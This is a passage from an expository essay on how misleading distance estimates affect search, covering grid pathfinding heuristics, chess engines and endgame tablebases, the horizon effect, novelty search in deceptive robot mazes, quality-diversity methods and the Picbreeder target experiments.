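The recipe also explains why greedy search fails at the wall. Only the wall makes the grid problem hard, and Manhattan distance is the length of the shortest path when the wall is removed. Without the wall, the goal is four moves from (2,0), straight through (3,0). Greedy search stops at (2,0) because the wall blocks the first of those moves. Going round the wall adds 6 moves that the estimate leaves out. If the goal were at (6,3), the wall would add none. The Manhattan distance and the shortest path from the start would both be 9, and greedy search would get past the same wall without trouble. A heuristic of this kind can therefore work for most pairs of start and goal on a map and still fail badly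 for some of them.

Dropping a different constraint gives a different distance. Applied to the grid, the planners' heuristic keeps the walls but drops the rule that a walker who moves to a new cell is no longer in the old one. Dropping that rule doesn't change the length of the shortest route for a single walker with a single destination, so the estimate at (2,0) is 10, which is exactly right. But computing it means finding the shortest route round the wall, which was the original problem.

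Veerapaneni and colleagues tried a compromise that accounts only for obstacles near the current position. Their heuristic takes the shortest path to the edge of a small window around a state and adds the ordinary distance from there to the goal. For the cell (2,0), a window reaching one cell in each direction raises the estimate from 4 to 6. Reaching two cells gives 8, and reaching three gives the correct 10, because the window then includes the end of the wall.

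They tested the idea with a simulated car on maps of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, 30% of them blocked at random, using weighted A*. With exact local estimates, the search on new maps typically examined about a tenth as many states as with the plain distance when the weight was 2, and less than a fortieth as many when it was 128. Exact estimates become slow to compute for larger windows, so they trained a neural network to predict them. The network's estimates gave a smaller reduction in states examined, from a factor of 1.7 at the lowest weight to almost 17 at the highest. The search still took longer overall than with the plain distance, because it examined only about 4,500 states a second with the network, compared with about 140,000 without it.

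## Chess: exact distance near the end, estimates before it

A chess program's goal is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can answer. The program can recognise checkmate with certainty by trying every reply. Because the opponent chooses every second move and tries to prevent mate, the winner needs an answer to every reply rather than a single route to the goal. The distance to the goal from a won position is the number of moves to mate if the winner forces it as quickly as possible and the loser delays it as long as possible.

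Chess programs can find a forced mate with *minimax*. The program lists its own moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves, and so on to a fixed depth. It then works backwards from the final positions, choosing the best move at each of its own turns and assuming the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the program. If a forced mate lies within that depth, the program finds it by checking for checkmate itself rather than relying on a proxy, so it will give up its queen if that forces mate.

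### The cost of looking further

Chess programmers usually assume about 35 legal moves per position. Each half-move (a move by one side) therefore multiplies the number of lines by 35. According to the release notes for version 18 of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, it can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. At that speed, a program that examined every line would need the following times:

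| Half-moves | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 3 milliseconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 4 seconds |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 75 minutes |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10^15 | 64 days |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10^18 | 214 years |

Searching six half-moves ahead is enough to find any mate in three. Programs search deeper by using *alpha-beta pruning*, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move. For example, if one move keeps the game level and the first reply to another wins the program's queen, the program can reject the second move without examining the other replies. With the moves in the best possible order, pruning cuts the lines for 12 half-moves to about 3.7 billion, which take seven seconds to search. That doubles the depth, but a typical game lasts around 80 half-moves.

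For most of the game, then, mate is too far ahead for the program to find, so it must estimate the value of the last position in each line it searches. The oldest estimate is material: a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Material indicates who is likely to win but, unlike the heuristic in A*, does not estimate how many moves remain. A player who is a queen ahead can still be mated on the next move.

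Today's engines use neural networks for the estimate. The notes for Stockfish 19, released in 2026, describe training on hundreds of billions of positions rescored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Leela learns from games against itself and searches promising lines more deeply than others.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament in which AlphaZero and Leela played both with and without look-ahead. Without it, each engine relied on its network's estimates alone. The ratings, on the Elo scale, were:

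| Engine | Estimate alone | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |

Leela's gain of 440 points corresponds to scoring about 93% against the version without look-ahead. Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own network to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each legal move. The network plays the move with the highest prediction, without explicit search, and reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on the chess site Lichess. Greedy play can therefore be very strong if the estimate is good enough, but this network learned its estimates from Stockfish, which had computed them by looking ahead.

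### Working backwards from mate

Near the end of a game, few enough pieces remain for a computer to calculate the exact distance to mate from every position. The result is an *endgame tablebase*. The computer starts from checkmate positions and works backwards.

When White has a king and queen against Black's lone king, symmetry reduces the possible placements to fewer than 40,000. The computer gives 0 to every position in which Black is in checkmate, then 1 to every position in which White can reach a 0 in one move. A position with Black to move gets a number only once all of Black's moves lead to numbered positions. Its number is one more than the highest of theirs, because Black chooses the longest defence. A position with White to move gets one more than the lowest number White can reach. The computer repeats these steps until it can number nothing more, and the positions left over are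 draws. No win in this ending takes White more than ten moves.

Suppose White's king is on c5 and the queen on h7, with Black's king on c8. (The letter is the column and the number is the row.) The table lists this position as 3 half-moves from mate. White moves the king to c6, reducing the distance to 2. Black's king can move only to b8 or d8, and either move reduces it to 1. White then mates by moving the queen to b7 if Black's king is on b8, or to d7 if it is on d8. In both cases the queen is next to Black's king and protected by White's.

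White is one queen ahead throughout. A program that counted material and looked one move ahead would give every safe move the same score, so it would be on a plateau. With the table, looking one move ahead is enough for perfect play, because every won position has a move that lowers the number by one, and Black has no reply that stops it from falling again. The method is the wavefront planner from the grid example, adapted for an opponent. Like that planner, it has to number many positions that no game will ever reach.

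A game starts with 32 pieces, but the number of possible positions limits the method to endings with far fewer. Lichess' *Op1* gives about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions with seven pieces, counting kings and pawns, and 3.8 × 10^16 with eight. Tables exist for all seven-piece endings, but Lichess has only a partial set for eight pieces and does not expect a full one soon. The partial set is limited to positions where at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same column. It covers only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in practical games, and it takes up 63 tebibytes.

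The longest known win with seven pieces takes 549 moves to mate. With eight, *Tablebase revelations* (2026) reports a win that takes 584 moves to reach the next winning capture or promotion, or mate if that comes first. A longer one may exist, because nobody has calculated all the eight-piece endings. Marc Bourzutschky, who works on these tables, had generated about 15% of the endings without pawns when he said in *Eight-piece tablebases* that he was fairly confident he had found the longest ones.

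Such wins involve very little visible progress. In one position with a forced mate in 200, White does not move the pawn until move 119. The exact distance falls by one with every move, while an estimate based on material would stay the same for most of them.

### Exact distance to a different goal

Not every tablebase measures distance to mate. Lichess describes three common measures:

| Measure | Counts the moves to |
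|---|---|
| Depth to mate | checkmate |
| Depth to conversion | checkmate, or a capture or promotion that keeps the win |
| Depth to zeroing | checkmate, or a capture or any pawn move that keeps the win |

The measures can lead to different moves. Suppose White has a king on b6 and a queen on c2, Black has a king on b8 and a rook on d1, and it is White's move. The quickest win is queen to c7, check, which forces Black's king to a8, followed by queen to a7, mate. This line has a depth to conversion of 2, because no conversion comes before mate. But the queen can take the rook at once, for a depth of 1. A player who minimises depth to conversion therefore takes the rook and gives mate on the third move instead of the second. The delay can be much longer. *Eight-piece tablebases* gives one record position as 517 moves to conversion but 545 to mate.

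Play that follows the second or third measure still ends in mate. Each capture or promotion brings the distance to zero, and a new count begins from the resulting position. A game can contain only a limited number of captures and pawn moves, so the series of counts has to end.

Each capture must keep the win. Two knights cannot force mate against a lone king, but they sometimes can against a king and a pawn, because the pawn still gives Black a legal move when the king has none. If Black had no legal move and was not in check, the game would be a draw by stalemate. Capturing the pawn therefore gives up the win unless the capture itself gives mate. A program that only minimized the distance to the next capture would draw games that it could have won with the tablebase. Conversion can safely replace mate as the goal only because the table also records which positions are won.

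Depth to zeroing produces the strangest play of the three measures, favouring early pawn moves even when they serve no obvious purpose. Lichess notes that these moves do not always look natural to human players. The measure exists because of the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Lichess calls it the only one of the three that reliably avoids such a draw where possible. The 584-move win requires the players to ignore this rule.

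### Pushing a loss over the horizon

A program that looks a fixed number of half-moves ahead can score a postponed loss as an avoided one. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named this the *horizon effect* in 1973.

Consider a program that plays Black, looks two half-moves ahead and counts material. White has a king on g4, a rook on a1 and pawns on b3 and c2. Black has a king on c7, a bishop on a2 and pawns on f7 and g7. The rook attacks the bishop, which cannot escape: the rook also covers b1, and the pawn on c2 protects the one on b3. Black's cheapest option is to take the pawn on b3 and lose the bishop for it, at a net cost of 2. The program compares these lines:

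| Black's move | White's best reply | Black's net loss |
|---|---|---|
| King to b7 | Rook takes bishop | 3 |
| Bishop takes pawn on b3 | Pawn takes bishop | 2 |
| Pawn from f7 to f5, check | King takes pawn | 1 |

The program gives check with the pawn. White has to deal with the check before taking the bishop, so the bishop is still on the board when the program counts material two half-moves later. White's king is now on f5, and the program faces the same choice again. It pushes the other pawn to g6 with check and loses that one too. With no more pawns to give up, it takes the pawn on b3. Black has lost 4 points of material instead of 2.

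Looking four half-moves ahead would not reliably prevent this. Two checks and two captures fill the four half-moves, so giving away both pawns scores the same as taking on b3 immediately.

One partial remedy, *quiescence search*, follows captures beyond the normal depth until the position settles, so the program doesn't count material in the middle of an exchange. It would not save Black here, because the normal search ends on Black's turn, and a typical quiescence search lets the side to move accept the current count without making a capture. The search therefore never reaches the move on which White takes the bishop. Another remedy, used in many programs, is to leave checks out of the depth limit. This would expose the loss in this sequence, but Black can also delay a loss without giving check, for example by attacking a more valuable piece.

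A program can miss gains as well as losses that lie beyond its search horizon. Human players used to beat programs by building up slow advantages that lay beyond the last half-move the program examined, such as a pawn that would become dangerous only in the endgame.

### When every move wins

Engines that score positions by the chance of winning can have trouble finishing a game from a clearly winning position, because nearly every sensible move scores close to 100%. These scores are roughly correct, but they no longer show which move brings mate nearer.

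The searchless network of Ruoss and colleagues shows how this happens. They converted Stockfish's score, measured in hundredths of a pawn, into a percentage with the formula

win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × score)).

A lead of one pawn gives a win percentage of 59%, a lead of a queen 96.5%, and a lead of two queens 99.9%, so the second queen adds only about three points. Ruoss and colleagues then divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the bin. The top bin starts at 99.2%, a lead of about 13 pawns, so every larger lead has the same label. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves instead of a score, but they recorded all such cases as 100%, which removed the exact distance to mate from the training data.

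In one game against a human, a small version of the network had a mate in three and played a move that led to a mate in five. The longer mate would still win if the network carried it out, but the network has no record of its earlier moves, so it may switch between winning plans without completing any. Each extra move also brings a small chance of a mistake. Ruoss and colleagues report that such games can end in a draw or even a loss.

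Ruoss and colleagues addressed this by bringing back look-ahead. If the network scores its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish does too, the program plays the one Stockfish ranks first. They also suggest the drift as one of three possible explanations for why the largest network was rated 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs, since people tend to resign lost positions and programs don't.

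Look-ahead alone does not always prevent the drift, since Leela searches and still drifted. In a game from June 2020, it had a winning position against Stockfish 11 by move 31 but took more than 180 further moves to checkmate. Stockfish, playing on from the same position, checkmated on move 52. Some chess programmers saw no fault in this, because a slow win earns the same point as a fast one. Others replied that a hundred aimless moves give the opponent chances to find a draw. The second argument is stronger because it gives a reason to hurry even if only the result counts.

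Leela's developers had already begun to address the problem. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a "moves left" output, which Haque (2021) describes as a prediction of the number of half-moves remaining in the game. The developers hoped the search would use it to win in fewer moves, with less "shuffling", their word for aimless moves in won positions. Karlson Pfannschmidt's *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?* (2020) suggested settings for an early test network and expected much less shuffling with them, but gave no measurements. Similar predictors of the number of steps remaining now guide some robots and theorem provers.

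The network predicts how long the game will actually last, rather than the tablebase distance. If it learns from games full of aimless moves, it will predict long endings even where a quick mate exists. The developers therefore also planned to use the output while generating training games, to train later networks to waste fewer moves.

Leela now uses the prediction mainly to choose between moves of nearly equal value. Its scores run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the default bonus for a shorter win is at most 0.03 and applies only when the score is above 0.80, equivalent to an expected 90% of the available points. A move scoring 0.97 can overtake one scoring 0.99 if its predicted game is much shorter, but a move scoring 0.90 cannot. Pfannschmidt's trial settings had allowed a bonus of up to 0.9 from a score of 0.3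 upwards, enough to rank a quick but doubtful win above a slow and nearly certain one. Version 0.30 raised the default threshold from 0 to 0.8 in 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lc0*.

The moves-left output remains in use, and NewReleases' *github LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.1*, from late 2025, lists a bug fix for it. Leela can also use tablebases to finish a game. One option, off by default, limits it to the winning moves with the shortest depth to zeroing, which its developers describe as faster but not necessarily optimal. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites the computer chess rating list of April 2026, in which Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444. Both engines still combine a learned estimate with look-ahead, and both can look up exact results once few enough pieces remain.

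## Maze robots and walking robots: ignoring the distance

Route planners and chess programs compensate for a misleading estimate by trying other moves in a model. Lehman and Stanley took a more drastic approach with simulated robots, removing the distance to the goal from the score and rewarding robots for ending up where no earlier robot had.

The main test was a maze with dead ends that lead close to the goal. A robot had 400 time steps to get within five units of the goal. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest wall in different directions, and four more showed roughly where the goal was. A neural network turned these ten readings into two commands, one for steering and one for speed.

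The program searched for a neural network that could drive the robot, rather than for a route, which a wavefront planner could have found immediately. Each move in the search changed the strength of a connection, added a connection or a neuron, or combined two networks. To score a network, the program let it drive the robot once and recorded where the robot stopped. Because the program could only change networks, it could not directly move the stopping point a little further down a corridor.

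The evolutionary method, NEAT, starts with small networks and lets them grow. It keeps 250 at a time and makes new ones mainly from those with the best scores. It also groups similar networks into species that compete mostly among themselves, so a network with a new neuron has some time to improve before competing with the rest.

### Scoring distance and scoring novelty

Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with three scores and left its other settings unchanged. The ordinary score was

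f = b − d,

where d is the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the goal, and b is a constant that keeps the score positive.

The *novelty* score compares the robot's final position with those of other robots. It is the mean distance to the k nearest of them:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μ_i),

where μ_i is the i-th nearest neighbour. Lehman and Stanley used 15 neighbours and squared the distances. A third score was a random number, as a control.

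Suppose that b = 300 and novelty is measured over only three neighbours. One robot stops in a dead end 40 units from the goal, and its nearest neighbours are earlier robots that stopped 1, 2 and 3 units away from it. Its distance score is 260, and its novelty is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 5. Another robot stops in an unexplored corridor 150 units from the goal, and its nearest neighbours are 30, 35 and 40 units away. Its distance score is only 150, but its novelty is about 1,240. A search on novelty therefore breeds from the robot in the corridor, whereas a search on distance picks the one in the dead end.

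The neighbours come from the current population and from an *archive* of earlier robots whose novelty exceeded a threshold when they first appeared. Without the archive, a place would count as new again once the population had moved away, and the search could wander back and forth. Novelty search still solved Lehman and Stanley's harder maze in all 40 runs when they capped the archive at 250 entries and overwrote the oldest.

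*Novelty search* uses the goal only to decide when to stop. The program checks whether each robot has reached it, but the result doesn't affect which networks reproduce.

### Results in two mazes

The medium maze has dead ends close to the goal. In the hard maze, a robot must first pass through areas much further from the goal than the dead ends are. Each score had 40 runs of up to 250,000 evaluations, where one evaluation is one robot's attempt at the maze.

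| Score | Medium maze, runs solved | Medium maze, average evaluations | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 40 | 56,334 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 |
| Random | 21 | not given | 4 |

Distance was a useful guide in the medium maze, where it succeeded in every run while random selection failed in almost half. In the hard maze, it was no better than choosing parents at random. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 runs, which took 35,109 evaluations on average.

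Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, repeated the comparison with 100 runs per maze. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 93 of them. Under the distance score, the best robots quickly got to about 40 units from the goal, then stopped improving because they were in a dead end. The distance score also failed in 29 of the 100 runs on the medium maze, which Lehman and Stanley's runs had always solved. This is probably because Gravina and colleagues stopped after 75,000 evaluations. Lehman and Stanley's distance runs averaged 56,334 evaluations with a standard deviation of almost 49,000, so many must have needed more than 75,000.

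Novelty search also produced smaller networks. Its solutions to the medium maze averaged 25 connections, compared with 67 for those found by distance-based search.

### A walking robot

Lehman and Stanley then evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, which had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. A fall ended the attempt. The network controlled the hips and knees, and its only two inputs showed whether each foot was touching the ground. The robot had no destination, so the ordinary score was the squared distance from the start.

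Nearly all early networks make the robot fall over immediately. A network that pitches the robot forward moves it farther than one that makes it swing its legs back and forth and fall on the spot. Walking requires swinging the legs, so the second network is the better starting point, but a search that rewards distance discards it. Novelty search keeps both networks as long as they make the robot fall in different ways.

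Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position once a second to distinguish different ways of moving. Over 50 runs, the best robots found by novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those found by distance-based search. The single best robot walked 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with distance-based search. About 80% of the novelty runs found a gait with a repeating rhythm, while more than 40% of the distance runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps.

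Novelty's advantage is smaller here than in the hard maze. Results varied widely between novelty runs, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres. The two scores also used different information, because novelty was based on the robot's position throughout the walk and distance only on where it ended. Lehman and Stanley defend this by arguing that adding the earlier positions to the distance score would have favoured a particular style of walking. The two scores also partly overlap on this task, because once robots have fallen in every direction near the start, the only new places are further away, so novelty rewards distance too.

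### What counts as a new behaviour

Novelty search can only reward differences that it measures. It compares robots using a set of numbers called the *behaviour description*, which is the final position for a maze robot and the series of positions for a walking robot. Several of Lehman and Stanley's further experiments show how much the results depend on this choice.

In one experiment, they removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could leave it. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and distance-based search in 2. In the closed maze, robots soon run out of new places to stop unless they get better at steering round walls, so novelty search finds the stepping stones to the goal on the way. Outside the maze, the empty space is unlimited, and a robot can reach a new spot by driving off in a slightly different direction. These robots score well on novelty but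 are no use as stepping stones. The walking robot was also on an open plane, but it could reach distant places only by walking well.

Lehman and Stanley expect similar trouble in pattern classification, where nothing like walls or physics limits what a network can do.

In another experiment, they used the distance score itself as the behaviour description, so a robot counted as new if its distance from the goal was new. This solved the closed hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, more than rewarding small distances did (four in this passage of the paper, not three) but far fewer than the 39 solved with final positions as the description.

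In the walled grid from the route-finding example, the start at (0,0), the cell (2,2) behind the wall and the cell (3,3) above it are all at Manhattan distance 6 from the goal. If behaviour is described by distance from the goal, all three count as the same behaviour. A walker that reaches (3,3) has found the way round the wall, but it gets no credit for novelty because earlier walkers have already stopped at distance 6.

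Merging places that are close together does much less harm. Lehman and Stanley laid square grids over the maze, from 2 by 2 cells up to about 17 million by 17 million, and treated all robots that stopped in the same cell as identical. Only four of 960 runs failed to solve the hard maze within 500,000 evaluations. The 4-by-4 grid was the slowest, averaging 117,107 evaluations, about three times as many as with exact positions. A robot that gets into a new corridor usually also gets into a new cell, so it still counts as new.

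Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) argue in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* that a description should treat two candidates as the same if their descendants have similar chances of reaching each level of fitness, since exploring from both would waste effort. If those chances differ, treating the candidates as the same can make the search overlook the better one.

They tested this on a 100-by-100 grid, where candidates had to get from one corner to the opposite one. Mutations moved a candidate up to three cells along each axis. When each candidate was described by its exact position, novelty search needed 63,440 evaluations on average. They then folded the grid along the diagonal from start to goal, so that mirror-image positions counted as the same. The average fell to 27,427, because mirror-image positions are equally good starting points for reaching the goal. Folding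 along the other diagonal merges just as many positions, but only 6 of 70 runs succeeded within two million evaluations. That fold puts the goal corner on top of the start corner, so candidates close to the goal have the same descriptions as those the search began with.

Extra detail can be as harmful as a bad merger. When the description included two extra points for each candidate that had no bearing on the goal, 21 of 70 runs failed. With three such points, 29 failed. The search spent its time finding new arrangements of these irrelevant points.

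In robot mazes, it is harder to tell in advance which details matter. Kistemaker and Whiteson compared the final position alone with a record of eight positions along the way. The final position worked better in the medium maze, and there was no significant difference in the hard one. In a new star-shaped maze with many narrow corridors, the final position did much worse. Kistemaker and Whiteson suspect that many robots got stuck at nearly the same points after taking different routes, and that the routes affected what their descendants could do. But the result did not fit their prediction, and they call it puzzling.

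They conclude that novelty search relies on prior knowledge tied to fitness, even though its score doesn't include fitness. This seems right for the maze. Final position is a good description because the goal is a position, and whoever chose that description knew this. But choosing it takes less knowledge than designing a good objective function. The designer has to know that position matters, but not which positions lead to the goal.

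### The objective or the measure?

The maze results may reflect a fault in straight-line distance, which ignores walls, rather than a problem with having an objective at all. Lehman and Stanley compared novelty only with straight-line distance and random selection, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The score could easily be improved by using the length of the shortest open path from the robot's final position to the goal, as the wavefront planner did on the walled grid. In the hard maze, a robot that stopped at the end of a blind alley would then score worse than one that stopped at the junction before it, because the first robot would have to come back to the junction.

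Computing this score requires a map of the walls and the robot's final position. The robot has no map, but the simulator does, because it has to detect when the robot hits a wall. Gravina and colleagues report the length of the shortest path from start to goal in each of their mazes, which is 240 units for the medium maze and 360 for the hard one. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) justifies the straight-line score by saying that the layout is not known in advance, but that is a rule the experimenters chose.

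In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2012) call the maze a metaphor for search. They accept that one could reward specific intermediate positions, but say the original aim was to study what happens when nobody knows the stepping stones, as in most problems of interest. On this reading, the experiment shows convincingly that closeness to the goal can be a bad substitute for knowing the route. It doesn't show how often people lack that knowledge, so the wider claim that ambitious goals are best approached without aiming at them needs evidence from other tasks.

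Woolley and Stanley's experiment suggests that knowing something about the route helps a lot. They let a person look at the robots' behaviour in the same mazes, pick out promising robots, and choose when to run a short novelty search or a short search on distance. The person could presumably see where the walls were, and this method needed only a third to a quarter as many evaluations as novelty search alone.

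Even a perfect map would not guarantee success. Every place short of the goal would have a better-scoring place next to it, but the search works by changing the network that controls the robot. Changing one connection can alter every turn the robot makes, and there may be no small change that keeps the robot on its route and takes it a little further. A controller could therefore be a local optimum even if no place in the maze short of the goal is one.

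The harder mazes that Gravina and colleagues built point the same way. In two with shortest paths of 442 and 552 units, distance never succeeded in 100 runs. Novelty search succeeded in 85 and 48. A misleading distance cannot explain those 52 failures in the longer maze, because novelty search doesn't use distance to the goal. Some of the difficulty must come from evolving a network that can drive such a long and winding route. (The researchers' own method, surprise search, predicts where the next robots will stop from the movement of earlier ones, and rewards robots that stop elsewhere. It succeeded in 99 and 67 runs.)

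People designed these mazes to be deceptive, so they are a poor guide to mazes in general. Gravina and colleagues also generated 60 mazes at random and ran each method 50 times on each. Novelty search had the higher success rate in 40% of the mazes, distance had it in 15%, and they tied in the remaining 45%. Novelty search needed about 76,000 evaluations on average, only 10% fewer than the 84,000 for distance. Both methods failed most often in the same mazes.

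Deceptive mazes remain a standard test. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) calls them a representative benchmark and uses them to test a version of novelty search that works on several maze tasks at once.

### Combining novelty with fitness

Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better than searching for an objective. One weakness is that it does not reward improving a solution after finding it. They suggest using an objective to refine the solutions it finds, or rewarding novelty and fitness together. They also cite Jean-Baptiste Mouret's replication of the maze experiment, in which novelty alone found solutions fastest but novelty combined with distance found more exact ones.

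Methods that look for a varied collection of good solutions have become known as *quality-diversity* methods. Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, describe several ways to combine the two pressures:

- A weighted sum adds the novelty and fitness scores.
- A two-objective search prefers one candidate to another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one.
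- Novelty search with local competition also uses two objectives, but replaces fitness with a candidate's rank among its nearest neighbours in behaviour.
- MAP-Elites divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the fittest candidate found in each.

Adding fitness can bring back the loss of stepping stones that novelty search was meant to prevent. Meyerson and Miikkulainen give an example with four candidates whose behaviour is a position on a line. The program has to delete one of them. It scales fitness and novelty to run from 0 to 1, using two neighbours for novelty, and adds them:

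| Position | Fitness | Total if the last candidate is at 21 | Total if the last candidate is at 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 21 or 22 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the last candidate at 21, the program deletes the one at 11. This is sensible because a slightly fitter candidate is right beside it. If the last candidate is one step further out, at 22, this small gain in novelty leads the program to delete the one at 0, which is the only candidate at the other end of the line. The survivors then span 12 units instead of 21. Two-objective search and local competition both make this mistake here.

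MAP-Elites avoids being misdirected by distance from the goal because candidates compete only within their own cell. In a deceptive maze, however, if the cells are small areas of the maze and fitness is closeness to the goal, all the robots in a cell have almost the same fitness, so it does little to distinguish them. Fitness is more useful when it measures something that position does not determine, such as the energy a robot used to reach its position.

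### Splitting the distance into many objectives

Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, kept the distance to the goal and did not reward novelty. They rewarded a robot at each time step for the distance it had moved towards the goal, and added up these rewards separately for each region of the maze. This gave 4, 16 or 64 objectives instead of one. Over the whole run, the rewards from all regions add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, which is equivalent to the old objective.

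They chose each parent by *lexicase selection*. The program puts the objectives in random order, keeps only the robots that do best on the first, then keeps only the best of those on the next, and so on until one robot is left. It shuffles the objectives again for the next parent.

The walled grid shows how this can help. One walker stops at (2,0), two steps closer to the goal than it started. Another continues up the wall and around it to (3,3), which is as far from the goal as the start. The first wins on total progress, 2 to 0. Counting progress left of the wall separately from progress at x = 3 and beyond gives the first walker scores of 2 and 0, and the second −1 and 1. Whenever the far region comes first in the shuffle, the program chooses the walker that got around the wall.

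A walker that stopped at (2,3), at the top of the climb, would score −1 and 0 and never beat the one at (2,0). In this example, the split rewards a detour only once it has started to help.

In the experiments, the search failed to solve the deceptive maze with a single objective but succeeded with 4, 16 and 64. MAP-Elites also solved it but took longer. Splitting the run into time periods worked about as well as splitting the maze into regions, so the method does not depend on knowing which places matter. With 16 or 64 objectives, the method also beat MAP-Elites at the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit every square of the board exactly once. The number of squares visited is a deceptive score because a tour that misses one square can look nothing like a complete one.

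Lehman and Stanley ended their paper by saying that people must be willing to abandon their highest goals to achieve them. Boldi and colleagues reply that one can break a goal into parts and work on those in random order. Their results are good evidence that a search can solve a deceptive maze using only progress towards the goal, provided it doesn't reduce that progress to a single number. They are weaker evidence against novelty search, because the comparison was with MAP-Elites and used only ten runs of each method. Lexicase selection is also known for keeping a population varied, so the improvement may come as much from variety as from the objectives.

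## Picbreeder and the argument against ambitious objectives

In the maze experiments, the researchers chose the goal before the search began. Visitors to Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016, bred pictures with no common goal, and some of the results were recognisable skulls, butterflies and cars. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) used six of these pictures as targets for a search, which mostly failed to reach them. Stanley and Lehman later made the much broader claim that people are less likely to achieve something ambitious if they aim at it.

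### Breeding pictures

A visitor to Picbreeder saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. The program mutated the parents, crossing them if there were several, and showed the visitor 15 new pictures to pick from. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and anyone could breed from it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a surviving record of 9,758 published pictures and their ancestors.

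A small neural network draws each picture. For every pixel, it takes the horizontal position x, the vertical position y and the distance from the centre, and returns the brightness. The neurons compute functions that make regular patterns easy to express. The bell-shaped Gaussian function of x, for example, has the same value at x and −x, so a pattern built on it is symmetric from left to right. A sine function gives repeating stripes. The networks start with five connections and one hidden neuron. NEAT, the evolutionary method from the maze experiments, gradually adds more.

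The skull, one of Picbreeder's best-known pictures, appeared after 74 generations. Its ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. One of the cars in Earle and colleagues' record descends from a frog, which came from an eye, which came from a face. The users who picked these ancestors liked them for their own sake. Woolley and Stanley report that trying to breed a particular thing, such as a flower or a butterfly, proved futile. They also report that newcomers without a plan often found an appealing picture within 10 to 30 generations, in many cases by starting from another user's picture.

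### Turning the pictures into targets

Woolley and Stanley ran their experiment with the same software as Picbreeder, so a failure could not be due to networks or mutations that were unable to produce the pictures. They replaced the user with an automatic score and raised the population from 15 to 150. They did 20 runs for each target, each lasting up to 30,000 generations.

The score compares a candidate with the target at 128 × 128 pixels. It uses the brightness of each pixel and the change in brightness between adjacent pixels. If one of these features has the value c in the candidate and t in the target, their difference counts as

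1 − e^(−5|c − t|),

which is 0 for a perfect match and approaches 1 as the values move apart. The program averages this over all the features to get an error E, and the score is 1 − E². A candidate that is off by 0.1 on every feature has an error of 0.39 and a score of 0.85.

A run succeeded if it produced a candidate scoring above 0.75. (Woolley and Stanley equate this with an average error of 5.75%, which fits their formula only if E is not squared. With the square, a candidate that was off by almost 14% on every feature would pass.)

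The table sets the original Picbreeder networks beside the averages for the successful runs. Network size is the number of functions, then the number of connections:

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Original network size | Runs solved, of 20 | Generations when targeted | New network size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 6 / 5 | 14 | 3,774 | 19.5 / 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 / 7 | 11 | 3,500 | 20.3 / 26.4 |
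| Eye | 12 | 10 / 16 | 1 | 4,840 | 18 / 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 9 / 12 | 0 | – | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 25 / 75 | 0 | – | – |
| Skull | 74 | 23 / 57 | 0 | – | – |

Each failed run at the skull scored 4.5 million pictures. On Picbreeder, 74 generations of 15 pictures come to 1,110.

Woolley and Stanley blame the objective. The eye's ancestors looked nothing like an eye for about the first seven generations, so a search that rewards likeness to the eye would discard them, and a more accurate comparison would penalise them even more. Woolley and Stanley also explain why the successful networks were so large. The score rewards any small change that makes part of the picture look more like the target, and each such change adds a little structure, so the network becomes a patchwork. By contrast, when a user picks a symmetrical pattern early on, all its descendants can build on that symmetry.

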